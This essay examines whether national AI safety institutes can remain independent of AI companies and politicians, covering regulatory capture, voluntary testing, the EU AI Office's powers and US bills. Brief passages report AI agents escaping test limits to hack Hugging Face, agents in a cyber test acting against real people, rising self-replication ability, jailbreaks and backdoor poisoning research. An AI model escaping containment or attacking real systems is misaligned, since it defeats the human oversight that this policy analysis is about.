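# Can national AI safety institutes stay independent of AI companies and of politicians?

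## What national AI safety institutes do, and what they depend on

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests the most capable AI models and researches their risks, usually without any power to regulate the companies that build them. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and other governments have since set up their own. Staff test, for example, whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a chemical weapon, whether a determined user can get past its safeguards, and whether it might deceive the people in charge of it. When possible, they test the model before its developer releases it.

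National AI safety institutes need cooperation from both AI companies and politicians. The companies own the models and employ many of the people who know how to test them. Politicians fund the institutes and decide what they are for. An institute is most useful to the public when it finds something that a company or a minister would rather not hear, so its independence from both is a concern.

### Where the institutes came from

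In *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, Kore and Dhawan trace the idea to April 2023, when the British government created a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. It was soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce ("frontier" meaning the most capable models). Its access to companies' models began with promises that Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, obtained from the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to let it examine their models before release.

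In November 2023 Sunak hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and his government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) described the institute's mission as "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. The document gave two main reasons for the state to do this work itself. Companies did most of the testing of advanced models internally, where no outsider could verify the results, and some tests touch on national security and need secret knowledge that only governments hold.

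The United States announced its own institute the same month and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Japan followed early in 2024. In 2025 Kore and Dhawan described a second wave that included India, Canada, Germany, Brazil and Israel, though some of these institutes were still only planned. Singapore had by then given a similar role to its existing Digital Trust Centre. An international network has linked these bodies since a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

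### The main institutes in late 2026

Britain's institute, called the AI Security Institute since February 2025, is part of central government. In July 2026 a new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the science and technology department that had housed it. He moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The institute has no regulatory powers. Its founding document ruled out any responsibility for decisions about releasing AI systems, and ministers added that it would not declare any system "safe". It is large for a body of its kind and says it has over 100 technical staff, up from a little over 30 around its first anniversary.

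The US institute is still part of NIST but has changed its name twice, and since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It too has no legal power over developers and works through voluntary agreements. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives no headcount but describes the institute as "industry's primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing and joint research. The institute must also represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. In March, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the institute, and the first was support for the adoption of AI throughout the US economy. The closest of the five to safety testing was support for the "secure deployment" of American AI.

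The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has a safety unit that does technical work comparable to that of the British and American institutes. The office also enforces the EU's AI Act, so it has legal powers over developers that those institutes lack.

### One test from start to finish

In Britain and the United States, a developer has to agree before anyone can test its new model ahead of release. The US institute negotiates voluntary agreements with individual companies, and the UK institute relies on what companies have promised. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, then asked the AI minister in the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) whether voluntary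 commitments were still sufficient. At this first step, the institute depends on the company, and to some extent on a politician with enough standing to get the company to sign.

Next the developer has to give the testers access to the model. This is voluntary, so the developer has a large say in which version they see, how early, and how much of the system they can inspect. The exception is when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training, because anyone can then download and run it. The Chinese company Z.ai did this with GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and the US institute assessed the model without special access. But such tests come after release, and these models are not the most advanced. The AI Security Institute found that on cyber tasks GLM-5.2 and another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven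 months earlier.

The institute then chooses its tests, and here politicians matter more. In 2023 the UK government named four areas:

- abilities that criminals or hostile states could misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons
- harms to society, among them bias, manipulation and damage to democracy
- the strength of the model's safeguards
- loss of control, meaning a model that deceives its operators, copies itself or resists human intervention

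Ministers can change such a list without passing a law. When Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the institute in February 2025, he also removed bias and freedom of speech from its remit, as Kore and Dhawan recount. NIST tells the US institute to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. Loss of control is not among them, though the wording does not exclude it. Companies also have some influence at this stage, because they have done most of the testing so far and know best where a new model is likely to be strong.

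Running the tests takes skilled people and a lot of computing power. Kore and Dhawan describe four common methods. Automated assessments score the model's answers to a large set of tasks. In red-teaming, experts try to make the model do something harmful. Uplift studies measure how much better people perform a dangerous task with the model's help than without it. NIST has a draft guide to these studies open for public comment until February 2027. In agent evaluations, testers give the model tools and some freedom to act, then watch what it does. People who can design such tests well are scarce, and AI companies pay them far more than governments do. The UK institute recruits in part from those companies and advertises that some of its senior staff used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute's money comes from the Treasury. In October 2026 the government announced an extra £120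 million for it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

The institute then gives its results to the developer, which can repair a weak safeguard, postpone the launch or release the model unchanged. The institute cannot require any of these, but it can tell the government what it found. The UK government wanted its testers to serve as an early warning system and to keep ministers informed as policy develops. A warning is useful only if the minister who receives it is willing to act on it, or at least to pass it on.

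Publication is the last step, and it may not happen. The UK institute committed at its founding to share findings "appropriately" with policymakers, companies, foreign partners and the public, which leaves it a lot of discretion. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model helps with a pathogen would be dangerous, and a developer that knows the exact test questions can train its model to pass them. But the institute could also use that discretion to hide an embarrassing result.

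An episode from late November 2026 illustrates these last steps, although it concerned the state of the field and not a single model. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, briefed Burnham on the growing risks. The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) that the institute believed current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. A company preparing a launch would hardly want a government to hear this. But the letter became public because the Prime Minister asked the institute to publish it, on the day he was calling for international limits on AI, and the finding suited him (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The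 episode is good evidence that the institute can deliver unwelcome news about the industry, but it gives almost no indication of what would happen if a prime minister wanted to keep the news quiet.

A national AI safety institute depends on others for models, staff, money and a mandate. AI companies supply the models and many of the staff, who may later go back to them. Ministers propose the institute's budget and legislators approve it. The mandate officially sets out what the institute may examine and whom it may tell, and in both London and Washington the government of the day has rewritten the institute's mandate.

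### What capture means

Critics fear that influence from AI companies will lead to regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account, established firms welcome strict rules, such as licensing requirements, because the rules keep new competitors out, and the regulator ends up protecting the firms it was meant to restrain.

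Later writers widened the idea of capture to cover rules that are too weak as well as rules that are too strict. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence through an identifiable mechanism. By this definition, a government is not captured if it makes a bad decision without industry influence, or if it takes a company's good advice. Weekly conversations between an institute's staff and OpenAI are therefore not enough to show capture, and the staff could not do their jobs without such contact.

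Two subtle kinds of influence matter more for a testing body than bribes and campaign donations. In information capture, the industry gains influence because an agency depends on it for facts, methods and ways of framing a problem. A company might withhold an awkward result, flood officials with more material than they can digest, or persuade them that one kind of risk deserves attention and another does not. In cultural capture, officials lean towards the views of people they see as their own kind, know socially or look up to, without any bargain taking place. Wei and colleagues take the idea of cultural capture from James Kwak, who used it to explain how financial regulators came to see the world as bankers did.

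Each kind of capture could affect an AI safety institute. A tester who sees only the version of a model that the developer chose to share is subject to information capture, even if everybody involved is honest. A tester who spent four years at a company, and whose friends still work there, may give it the benefit of the doubt without noticing. Wei and colleagues also list a structural outcome, in which an agency with two missions may achieve only one of them. The US institute faces this risk because it must both test American models for danger and help American AI spread.

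### What seventeen interviews found

To learn which of these mechanisms were at work in AI policy, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts in January and February 2024, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Thirteen were from American institutions: one serving and one former congressional staffer, five researchers, and six people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Three others were from EU think tanks, and one was British. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible mechanisms and asked what was missing and which mechanisms mattered most at the time. Two of the researchers then coded the transcripts independently, and the other two settled disagreements.

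The counts below cover the channels that experts named most often and a few that hardly anyone named.

| Channel of influence | How it works | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies frame the problem, or supply priorities and yardsticks that officials adopt | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies lobby directly, in meetings, hearings and at dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies fund or promote researchers, who then influence officials | 10 |
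| Information management | Companies withhold, select or distort what officials learn | 9 |
| Status | Officials defer to people with greater expertise or social standing | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Companies give money or favours to elected officials | 4 |
| Information overload | Companies send officials more than they can assess | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | Companies stall a process from within or through the courts | 1 |
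| Private threats | Companies threaten lawsuits or bad publicity | 0 |

The experts disagreed about the revolving door, the movement of staff between government and industry. Some did not think it was a major issue yet. Others expected it to grow once governments had real rules to enforce, because people who had written or applied those rules would be valuable to the companies. One compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few credible experts worked outside the industry. Another, a researcher, described talking with a group of people who were very critical of corporate influence at an academic conference on fairness in computing. The researcher asked how many of them had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large share had.

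These numbers should be read with caution because the sample was small and came partly from the researchers' own contacts, and because experts who see a list of mechanisms will tend to recognise things on it. A count of mentions measures how widely people worry about a channel, but it is weak evidence of how well the channel works. The research also covered US AI policy in general, mostly the lobbying of Congress, at a time when the institutes were about three months old and had almost no record to judge. Most of the experts did not think US policy was captured, and none suggested that AI regulators identified with the industry the way Kwak described in finance.

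I would still, on this evidence, rank influence over facts and framing well above threats and gifts as the thing to watch.

The experts' concerns centred on what officials know and how they see the problem, which matters for evaluators because what they produce is information. One former congressional staffer said that companies like to fight "in the technical weeds", where they have the better data. A testing institute works on these technical details and gives the state people who can dispute the companies' figures. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical capacity inside government as a defence against capture. But the institute gets that capacity largely from the companies, so while it can help prevent capture, it is also an obvious target for it.

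### Two kinds of independence

Theories of capture deal with influence from industry. They are much less useful for understanding political interference, meaning pressure from ministers or the White House over what an institute tests, concludes or publishes, or over who runs it. An institute can be independent of companies but not of politicians, or the reverse. For example, it might be free to publish findings that embarrass OpenAI but not findings that embarrass the Prime Minister.

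Protecting an institute's independence from companies can weaken its independence from politicians, as the UK institute's move to the Cabinet Office illustrates. The institute cannot compel developers to do anything, so its best protection against a company that stalls is political backing, which it now has more of. At the end of November 2026, Burnham personally questioned Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about the risks, and he asked AI companies to work with the institute on new standards. But the Cabinet Office is also responsible for getting the civil service to adopt AI, and a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government is meant to use AI to promote growth. Leung became both vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to that taskforce in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*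 (2026). The arrangement allows safety concerns to be raised where the government makes its AI strategy, but it also means that findings which might slow adoption go to people whose job is to speed it up.

### Why capture a body that has no powers?

Capture is a concern even for an AI safety institute that cannot ban, fine or license anything, and whose tests companies can decline to take part in. The institute has credibility, which is valuable to a company about to release a powerful model because it can tell customers, investors and legislators that government scientists examined the model before launch. The institute may insist that it never certifies a model as safe, but it has little control over what a busy minister concludes from the fact that the model was tested.

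Safety institutes are comparable to financial auditors. An auditor cannot shut down a company, but investors rely on its signature, and Wei and colleagues count too close a relationship between a company and its auditors as a distinct form of capture. An institute's report that is too mild harms the public indirectly, by making a release look safer than it is, and it can also make legislation look less urgent. Kore and Dhawan note that some critics already suspect governments may use the institutes to delay or replace stricter regulation.

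An official test reassures people only if they believe the testers would have reported a bad result. An obviously deferential institute would therefore be of little use to anyone, and scientists with reputations to protect have their own reasons to resist such deference. A company would gain more from an institute that was accurate nearly all the time but withheld one or two important findings. Outsiders see only what the institute publishes, so they would struggle to tell it from an independent one.

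## The case for close, voluntary cooperation with AI companies

Britain built its institute on the view that a government learns more about AI from companies that want to work with it than from companies it has to compel. People who hold this view see close ties to the companies as a strength, because they think good testing depends on them.

Writing as the institute's director, Beaumont (2025) said in *Our 2025 year in review* that developers kept working with it because its tests were "rigorous, reproducible and grounded in real-world risk". Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, told CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, that the institute owed its success to "political will early on, freedom to operate, funding, and attracting top talent", a list that leaves out legal powers. In the same article, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called third-party testing "a really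 important part of the AI ecosystem", which supports such testing but commits his company to very little.

### Why closeness might help

The argument for close cooperation starts from the fact that developers and governments each have knowledge the other wants, which gives them a stronger reason to work together than goodwill does. After months of training a model, a developer knows which skills have improved sharply since the last version and which safeguards caused problems. An outsider who sees only the finished product has to rediscover all this in the short time before launch. Governments, in turn, hold the classified knowledge that some national security tests need.

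Good tests also depend on details that only the developer can supply. For example, a commercial chatbot often has several layers of protection against dangerous questions about pathogens. Training teaches the model to refuse, and separate filters screen the question and the answer. A tester who gets a refusal cannot tell which layer produced it, or whether the others would have worked. The developer can switch the layers off one at a time so that the tester can check each one.

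Developers are also well placed to judge how much effort a test needs. In July 2026 the institute warned that companies and policymakers may underestimate a model's hacking ability if they test it on a small computing budget, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

The next step in the argument is that companies will be more candid with an institute that cannot punish them. If the recipient of a document can impose fines, the document is potential evidence, so lawyers will review it before it is sent and engineers will write less down. A partner with no powers can hear about a problem while the company is still unsure what the problem is. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, relied on this reasoning in a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026),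 where he said that close collaboration with industry "enables information-sharing to mitigate risks". This is plausible, but it is the weakest step in the argument because Narayan offered no comparison. A fair test would compare what a company tells the British institute with what it tells the EU's AI Office, which can demand answers.

Finally, trust allows testing to start before any law exists. Britain still has no legislation on the safety of frontier AI, yet the institute had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. When Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous to release in 2026, the institute was the only body outside the United States to get access, and within a week it published a warning that Mythos could hack into critical infrastructure that had previously been secure. Few legislatures could have agreed on a legal definition of "frontier model" that quickly.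 In UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025), Narayan similarly described a government that learns to understand these systems "as they evolve, not after the fact".

Narayan supported the idea with a historical example in an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). He said Parliament had passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 it created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors at first. He concluded that protecting people takes expert institutions as well as laws. But the example fits poorly with a purely voluntary model, because the Factory Act of 1833 also allowed inspectors to enter a mill without its owner's consent. Narayan himself promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

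### What cooperation has produced

The clearest success was the testing of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. Before the release, the institute found over a dozen weaknesses that could have helped people make biological weapons, and CEPA reports that OpenAI fixed them all before the model launched. Without early access, testers could have found these weaknesses only after the public had started using the model.

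Other accounts suggest that this was not a one-off. Beaumont wrote that biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks (techniques that get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of forbidden questions). Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that the institute had found "a large number" of vulnerabilities that companies addressed before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, also put the number at dozens and judged the institute "highly effective" over its first three years.

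These figures are all vague, and official reports do not make them more precise. The science department that housed the institute until July published its annual report for 2025–26 that month. The report's performance review gave the number of models tested and mentioned access agreements with the major developers, but did not give the number of vulnerabilities found or fixed (DSIT, 2026). The department placed the institute's work under the goal of "technology you can trust", but its one key indicator for that goal was the share of adults who had recently come across potentially harmful content online, which does not measure the institute's work on vulnerabilities.

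A total would be less useful anyway than knowing how serious each weakness was, whether the company repaired it before launch, and who tested the repair. Beaumont also reported 62,000 vulnerabilities from an exercise on AI agents with the security company Grey Swan. The gap between "dozens" and 62,000 probably arose largely because the teams counted vulnerabilities differently. The institute also acknowledged in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested. This is compatible with what the minister told Parliament, since a company can fix a dozen vulnerabilities and leave others. But it means that repairs before release have made models harder to misuse without making them secure.

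The institute's testing software may matter as much as its tests. Inspect is an open-source tool for writing evaluations and running them on different models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. Beaumont lists companies and academics among the users of the wider set of tools, which includes InspectCyber, for hacking tests, and ControlArena, for experiments on keeping AI agents under control.

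Inspect is directly relevant to the worry about agenda-setting that Wei and colleagues recorded, because a public body built this testing tool and some companies have adopted it. Open tools also let outsiders repeat tests they distrust, but only on models they can access, which excludes unreleased versions and versions with their safeguards removed.

Joint research is a closer form of cooperation than testing. In November 2025 the institute agreed a research partnership with Google DeepMind that covers shared access to data and joint publications. One topic is chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, to try to catch bad plans early. Others are how AI affects people's emotional and social lives and how it affects the economy. With Anthropic, the institute ran what Beaumont called the largest study to date of backdoor data poisoning,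 in which an attacker plants text in a model's training data so that a trigger later makes the model misbehave. The study showed that even tiny corruptions can spread through training. The British government also has broader memorandums of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, all of which include commitments to work with the institute.

A university would struggle to do some of this alone, because it has neither the models nor the internal data. The drawback is that co-authors have to agree on a text, and a researcher who is writing a paper with Google DeepMind in the spring may also have to judge one of its models in the summer. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, would like to bring the two sides closer still. He told MPs that independent experts should check how developers manage risk, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate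 with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

### Would a partner embarrass its partners?

Critics of this arrangement doubt that the institute would publish something that seriously hurt a company it works with. Even without a threat, everyone involved knows that the institute needs the company's next model and that the company decides whether to provide it. A researcher choosing between two words for a weak safeguard therefore has a reason to pick the milder one. The government's own description can make the work sound like consulting. According to the *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, testing "helps companies make risk-aware deployment decisions".

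Defenders reply that concern for its reputation keeps the institute honest. Its influence depends on people believing its results, and once a model is public, thousands of people start trying to break it. The institute's scientists would not want to look incompetent or compliant by praising a safeguard that hobbyists then defeated in an afternoon. They also answer to their peers. The institute published a study in *Science* on AI persuasion, with more than 76,000 participants, and its advisers include Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research.

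The institute has shown some willingness to publish embarrassing information about itself. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed that AI agents in one of the institute's cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

But reputation works as a discipline only where outsiders can check the result. They can check a released chatbot's safeguards, but not what the institute saw in an early version or told the company in private. The institute's special access matters most for this private work.

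Several published findings might have displeased a cooperating company, but most are less awkward than they first appear. At the start of December 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the institute's most difficult cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) to date. The result publicly linked a partner to a dangerous ability, but it also showed customers that OpenAI's models are extremely good at a difficult technical task. The warning about Mythos named Anthropic, but Anthropic had already called the model too dangerous to release, so the institute was backing up the company's own account.

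The finding that every system has vulnerabilities is harder to read as an advertisement. So is the institute's report that success rates on its self-replication tests, which measure the skills a model would need to copy itself, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Both findings are bad news for the whole industry, though companies can more easily tolerate bad news that applies equally to their rivals.

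The November letter from de Zoete and Burnikell to Burnham is a similar case. They wrote that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they stressed how uncertain they were. That was a blunt thing to write about companies the institute depends on. But Burnham told MPs that people in the AI labs had themselves been saying that intervention was needed, so the directors were not contradicting everyone they work with.

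None of these shows the institute naming a company, describing a specific failure of its safeguards, and publishing over the company's objections. Waiting until a flaw is fixed is reasonable, because describing it publicly helps attackers, and security researchers routinely give software makers time to fix a flaw before announcing it. That reason is weaker once the company has fixed the flaw, and it does not apply if the company refuses to fix it. The record so far does not show whether the institute would speak up in such a case.

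### What would count against this view

Supporters of the voluntary model should worry if outside researchers repeatedly and easily find serious weaknesses in models that the institute tested and described in mild terms. That would suggest either that working closely with companies does not produce better tests or that the institute softens its results.

A second warning sign would be the institute staying silent after a company launched a model with a grave flaw the institute had reported. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, credits voluntary cooperation with enabling the institute's "invaluable work". It also warns that such cooperation does not guarantee access, disclosure of incidents, or action when the public and company assessments of a model differ. The known repairs do not resolve this last concern, because the companies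 agreed to make them. A dispute over a repair that would delay a launch by six months would be much better evidence.

The case for voluntary cooperation would also be weaker if companies cut back access after an awkward publication, or if the institute let them edit its findings without telling readers. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that another evaluator published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe. Companies also held new models back from the institute for 17 days in 2026, but this is weaker evidence on this point because the White House had asked them to. If the AI Office can get equally candid information by legal demand, the claim that companies share more with a partner than with an enforcer is wrong.

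The most persuasive evidence for voluntary cooperation would be a case in which the institute published a damaging finding about a named model against the developer's wishes, and the developer still handed over its next model for testing. This would show that the central claim of the voluntary approach held in the kind of case its critics have in mind.

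## The case for a body with its own legal powers

Critics of the voluntary approach want the legislature to write an institute's powers and protections into law, so that its independence does not depend on whether a company or a minister can tolerate its latest finding. In a September 2026 letter to US Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, welcomed AI companies' recent promises of openness but wrote that these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits.

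A law can give an institute power over companies, such as a right to demand a model for testing. It can also protect the institute from the government, for example by making its director hard to dismiss. Few current proposals do both.

People can favour legal safeguards and still want close contact with the industry. Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, recommends such contact under formal rules, including public disclosure of meetings and an independent body to monitor industry influence.

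### Six safeguards

An institute with a legal right to demand access does not need a company's consent. It gets the next model even after a harsh report, so its staff have less reason to soften their wording. But the right would be weak without a penalty for refusal, and if it covered only the finished product, testers could not switch off a model's safeguards one at a time.

A duty to publish makes an institute less dependent on both companies and ministers. When publication is optional, someone at the institute has to choose to embarrass a powerful person, who can put pressure on them. A duty makes publication the default, so anyone who wants to withhold results has to justify it. The duty would need exceptions for dangerous details, and an institute under pressure could stretch them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion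 draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, partly addresses this problem, but only for companies' own safety reports. A company could black out trade secrets or security information, but it would have to describe the kind of material it removed, explain why, and keep the full text for five years. A legislature could hold an institute to the same rule.

Peru's telecoms and energy regulators publish the comments they receive on proposed rules and explain why they accepted or rejected them, as von Knebel describes. If an institute did the same with developers' comments on its draft reports, readers could see which developers had asked for milder wording.

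A director does not have to please the minister to keep the job if the term is fixed and the minister can remove them only for cause, such as misconduct, and not for disagreement. The US Constitution limits Congress's power to offer this protection. A director with a fixed term also knows when they will need other work. Von Knebel cites evidence that commissioners who later took industry jobs became more supportive of industry in their final year in office. The brief suggests making regulators wait at least two years before joining a company they oversaw, but acknowledges that this may deter good candidates.

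If an institute's funding is set for several years, a government cannot use the yearly budget to punish it for an unwelcome report. This is hard to arrange in the United States, because even when a law authorises spending for several years, Congress still has to appropriate the money, usually one year at a time. A levy on companies could avoid that vote, but it might make the institute dependent on the industry instead.

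An outside board can stand between the director and the minister and check the institute's methods. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu illustrates the need for such checks with a White House executive order from June 2026. Under the order, the head of the National Security Agency sets a secret standard for dangerous hacking ability and also decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. Liu wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to act as outside assessors because they do not rely on developers' money. But these centres work under contract to the Defense Department, so they are better protected from AI companies than from the government. Liu would also keep the scheme voluntary and leave the final decision to federal agencies, so the proposal supports outside review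 but not legal powers over companies.

Any board also needs the right members. When the EU convened 52 experts to write ethical guidelines for AI, only four were ethicists, and the group dropped proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens.

If the law requires an institute to report to a parliamentary committee as well as to its minister, the minister cannot easily suppress unwelcome findings. This works only if the institute writes the report itself and includes its findings as well as its budget and priorities.

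### The EU AI Office as a working example

The EU's AI Office already has much of the power over companies that American campaigners want a government body to have. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have had legal duties since August 2025, but the office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes a set of escalating powers.

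The office can start by demanding documents, such as technical documentation and summaries of training data (Article 91). If these are not enough, or if a panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so, and it can request access to the source code (Article 92). If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the developer to fix the problem or, at the extreme, withdraw the model from the EU market (Article 93). Before it requests access to a model or requires a remedy, the office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers commitments in a dialogue about remedies, the European Commission can make them legally binding.

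The Commission can back all of these powers with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101). For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would exceed €9 billion. The Commission can fine a company merely for refusing a request for information, and the rules apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* explains.

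These powers make the office much less dependent on developers' consent, but they suit investigations better than routine pre-deployment testing. The office can demand a model only if the documents provided are inadequate or the panel has issued an alert, whereas the UK institute can test a model before launch whenever the developer agrees.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed loosening the Act through the Digital Omnibus, a package that would delay the rules on high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The delay did not cover the office's powers over general-purpose models, which took effect on schedule, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The package would also give the office more systems to supervise, which Christoph expected to stretch its small staff further.

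According to Wilson Sonsini, the office's guidance from the summer of 2026 named "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred first tool, with formal powers available if talks did not resolve its concerns. This resembles the British approach, except that both sides know what the office can do if the talks fail. Christoph warns that if the dialogues produce only vague assurances, companies will conclude that the office is unwilling to confront them.

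The Commission's record with a similar law is moderately encouraging. Its powers over large online platforms under the Digital Services Act began to apply in August 2023, and within months it opened formal proceedings against X. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that they made platforms take the law more seriously. In January 2026 the Commission used the same law to investigate X again, over sexually explicit images and its Grok tool, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The AI Office could not yet use its own powers, so the choice of law does not suggest reluctance to use them. However, the team enforcing the platform rules was larger and had years of experience in competition cases.

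The AI Office is a weaker model for independence from politicians. It belongs to the Commission, which imposes the fines and also runs the EU's trade policy, so a decision to fine an American developer could easily become a diplomatic question. The law still offers some protection, because to take a power away from the AI Office, the Commission would have to propose a new law and win over the European Parliament and the member states. That is slower than the process in the UK, where Peter Kyle took bias out of the institute's remit without a vote, and it gives opponents time to object.

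### Where the American and British bills stand

In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for H.R. 9363, a bill that would put the US institute into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would give the institute no new power over companies. Under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), developers would submit models for testing by voluntary agreement. The director could choose to publish evaluations, but would need a company's consent to release any information the company had provided. A company might argue that this rule covers test results from an unreleased model it had lent to the institute. If that argument succeeded, the company could block publication of some of the most important findings.

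The draft from Obernolte and Trahan is more ambitious. It would require the largest developers to publish safety plans, and the institute would license private auditors and review their reports. The two texts compare as follows on the six safeguards and on how long the institute's legal basis would last.

| Provision | H.R. 9363, committee text | Great American AI Act, discussion draft |
|---|---|---|
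| Right to demand access | No, testing is voluntary | No, but developers must report serious incidents to the institute |
| Duty to publish | No, the director may publish evaluations | Only periodic summaries of private audits, with redactions |
| Protected director | No, the Commerce Secretary appoints one with no fixed term | No, the same arrangement |
| Multi-year money | Authorises $20 million a year for 2027–2032 | Authorises $100 million a year for 2027–2029, and allows fees |
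| Outside board | No | No |
| Report to Congress | Yearly, from the Secretary | Yearly, from the director |
| Expiry | Five years after enactment | Three years after enactment |

Neither text would protect the institute from a Commerce Secretary who disliked its findings. Both would let the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council and the White House science office, which bypasses the Secretary but not the president. The yearly reports would cover new security-relevant abilities of AI systems in general and would not have to give results for named models. The expiry dates also weaken the institute's independence, because needing Congress to renew it within a few years gives it a reason to avoid offending members of Congress.

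The draft includes penalties of up to $1 million per violation, for each day it continues, for developers who break its transparency rules, but the institute could not impose them. It would refer cases to the Attorney General, a member of the president's cabinet, who would decide whether to sue. State attorneys general who opted into the reporting system could also bring cases, even if the federal Attorney General did not.

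The committee's disagreement over H.R. 9363 was about money. Congress had provided up to $10 million for the institute in 2026. According to Roll Call, Obernolte, who also sponsored this bill, called its $20 million a year "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment and left the figure to be decided later.

A Senate bill that Todd Young introduced in February also relies heavily on voluntary measures, according to congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*. Another House bill, H.R. 8516, would establish the institute only "subject to the availability of appropriations", according to the text on the legislation-tracking site Bill Sponsor. An institute could therefore exist in law without money to operate.

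Other proposals go much further. In September, senators were discussing whether to let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft would also override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed a framework with a federal testing role (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

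The senators' plan would give the Commerce Secretary real leverage over companies. But the Secretary serves the president and could spare a favoured company's model regardless of what the testers had found. An institute inside this system might well gain better access without being any freer to publish.

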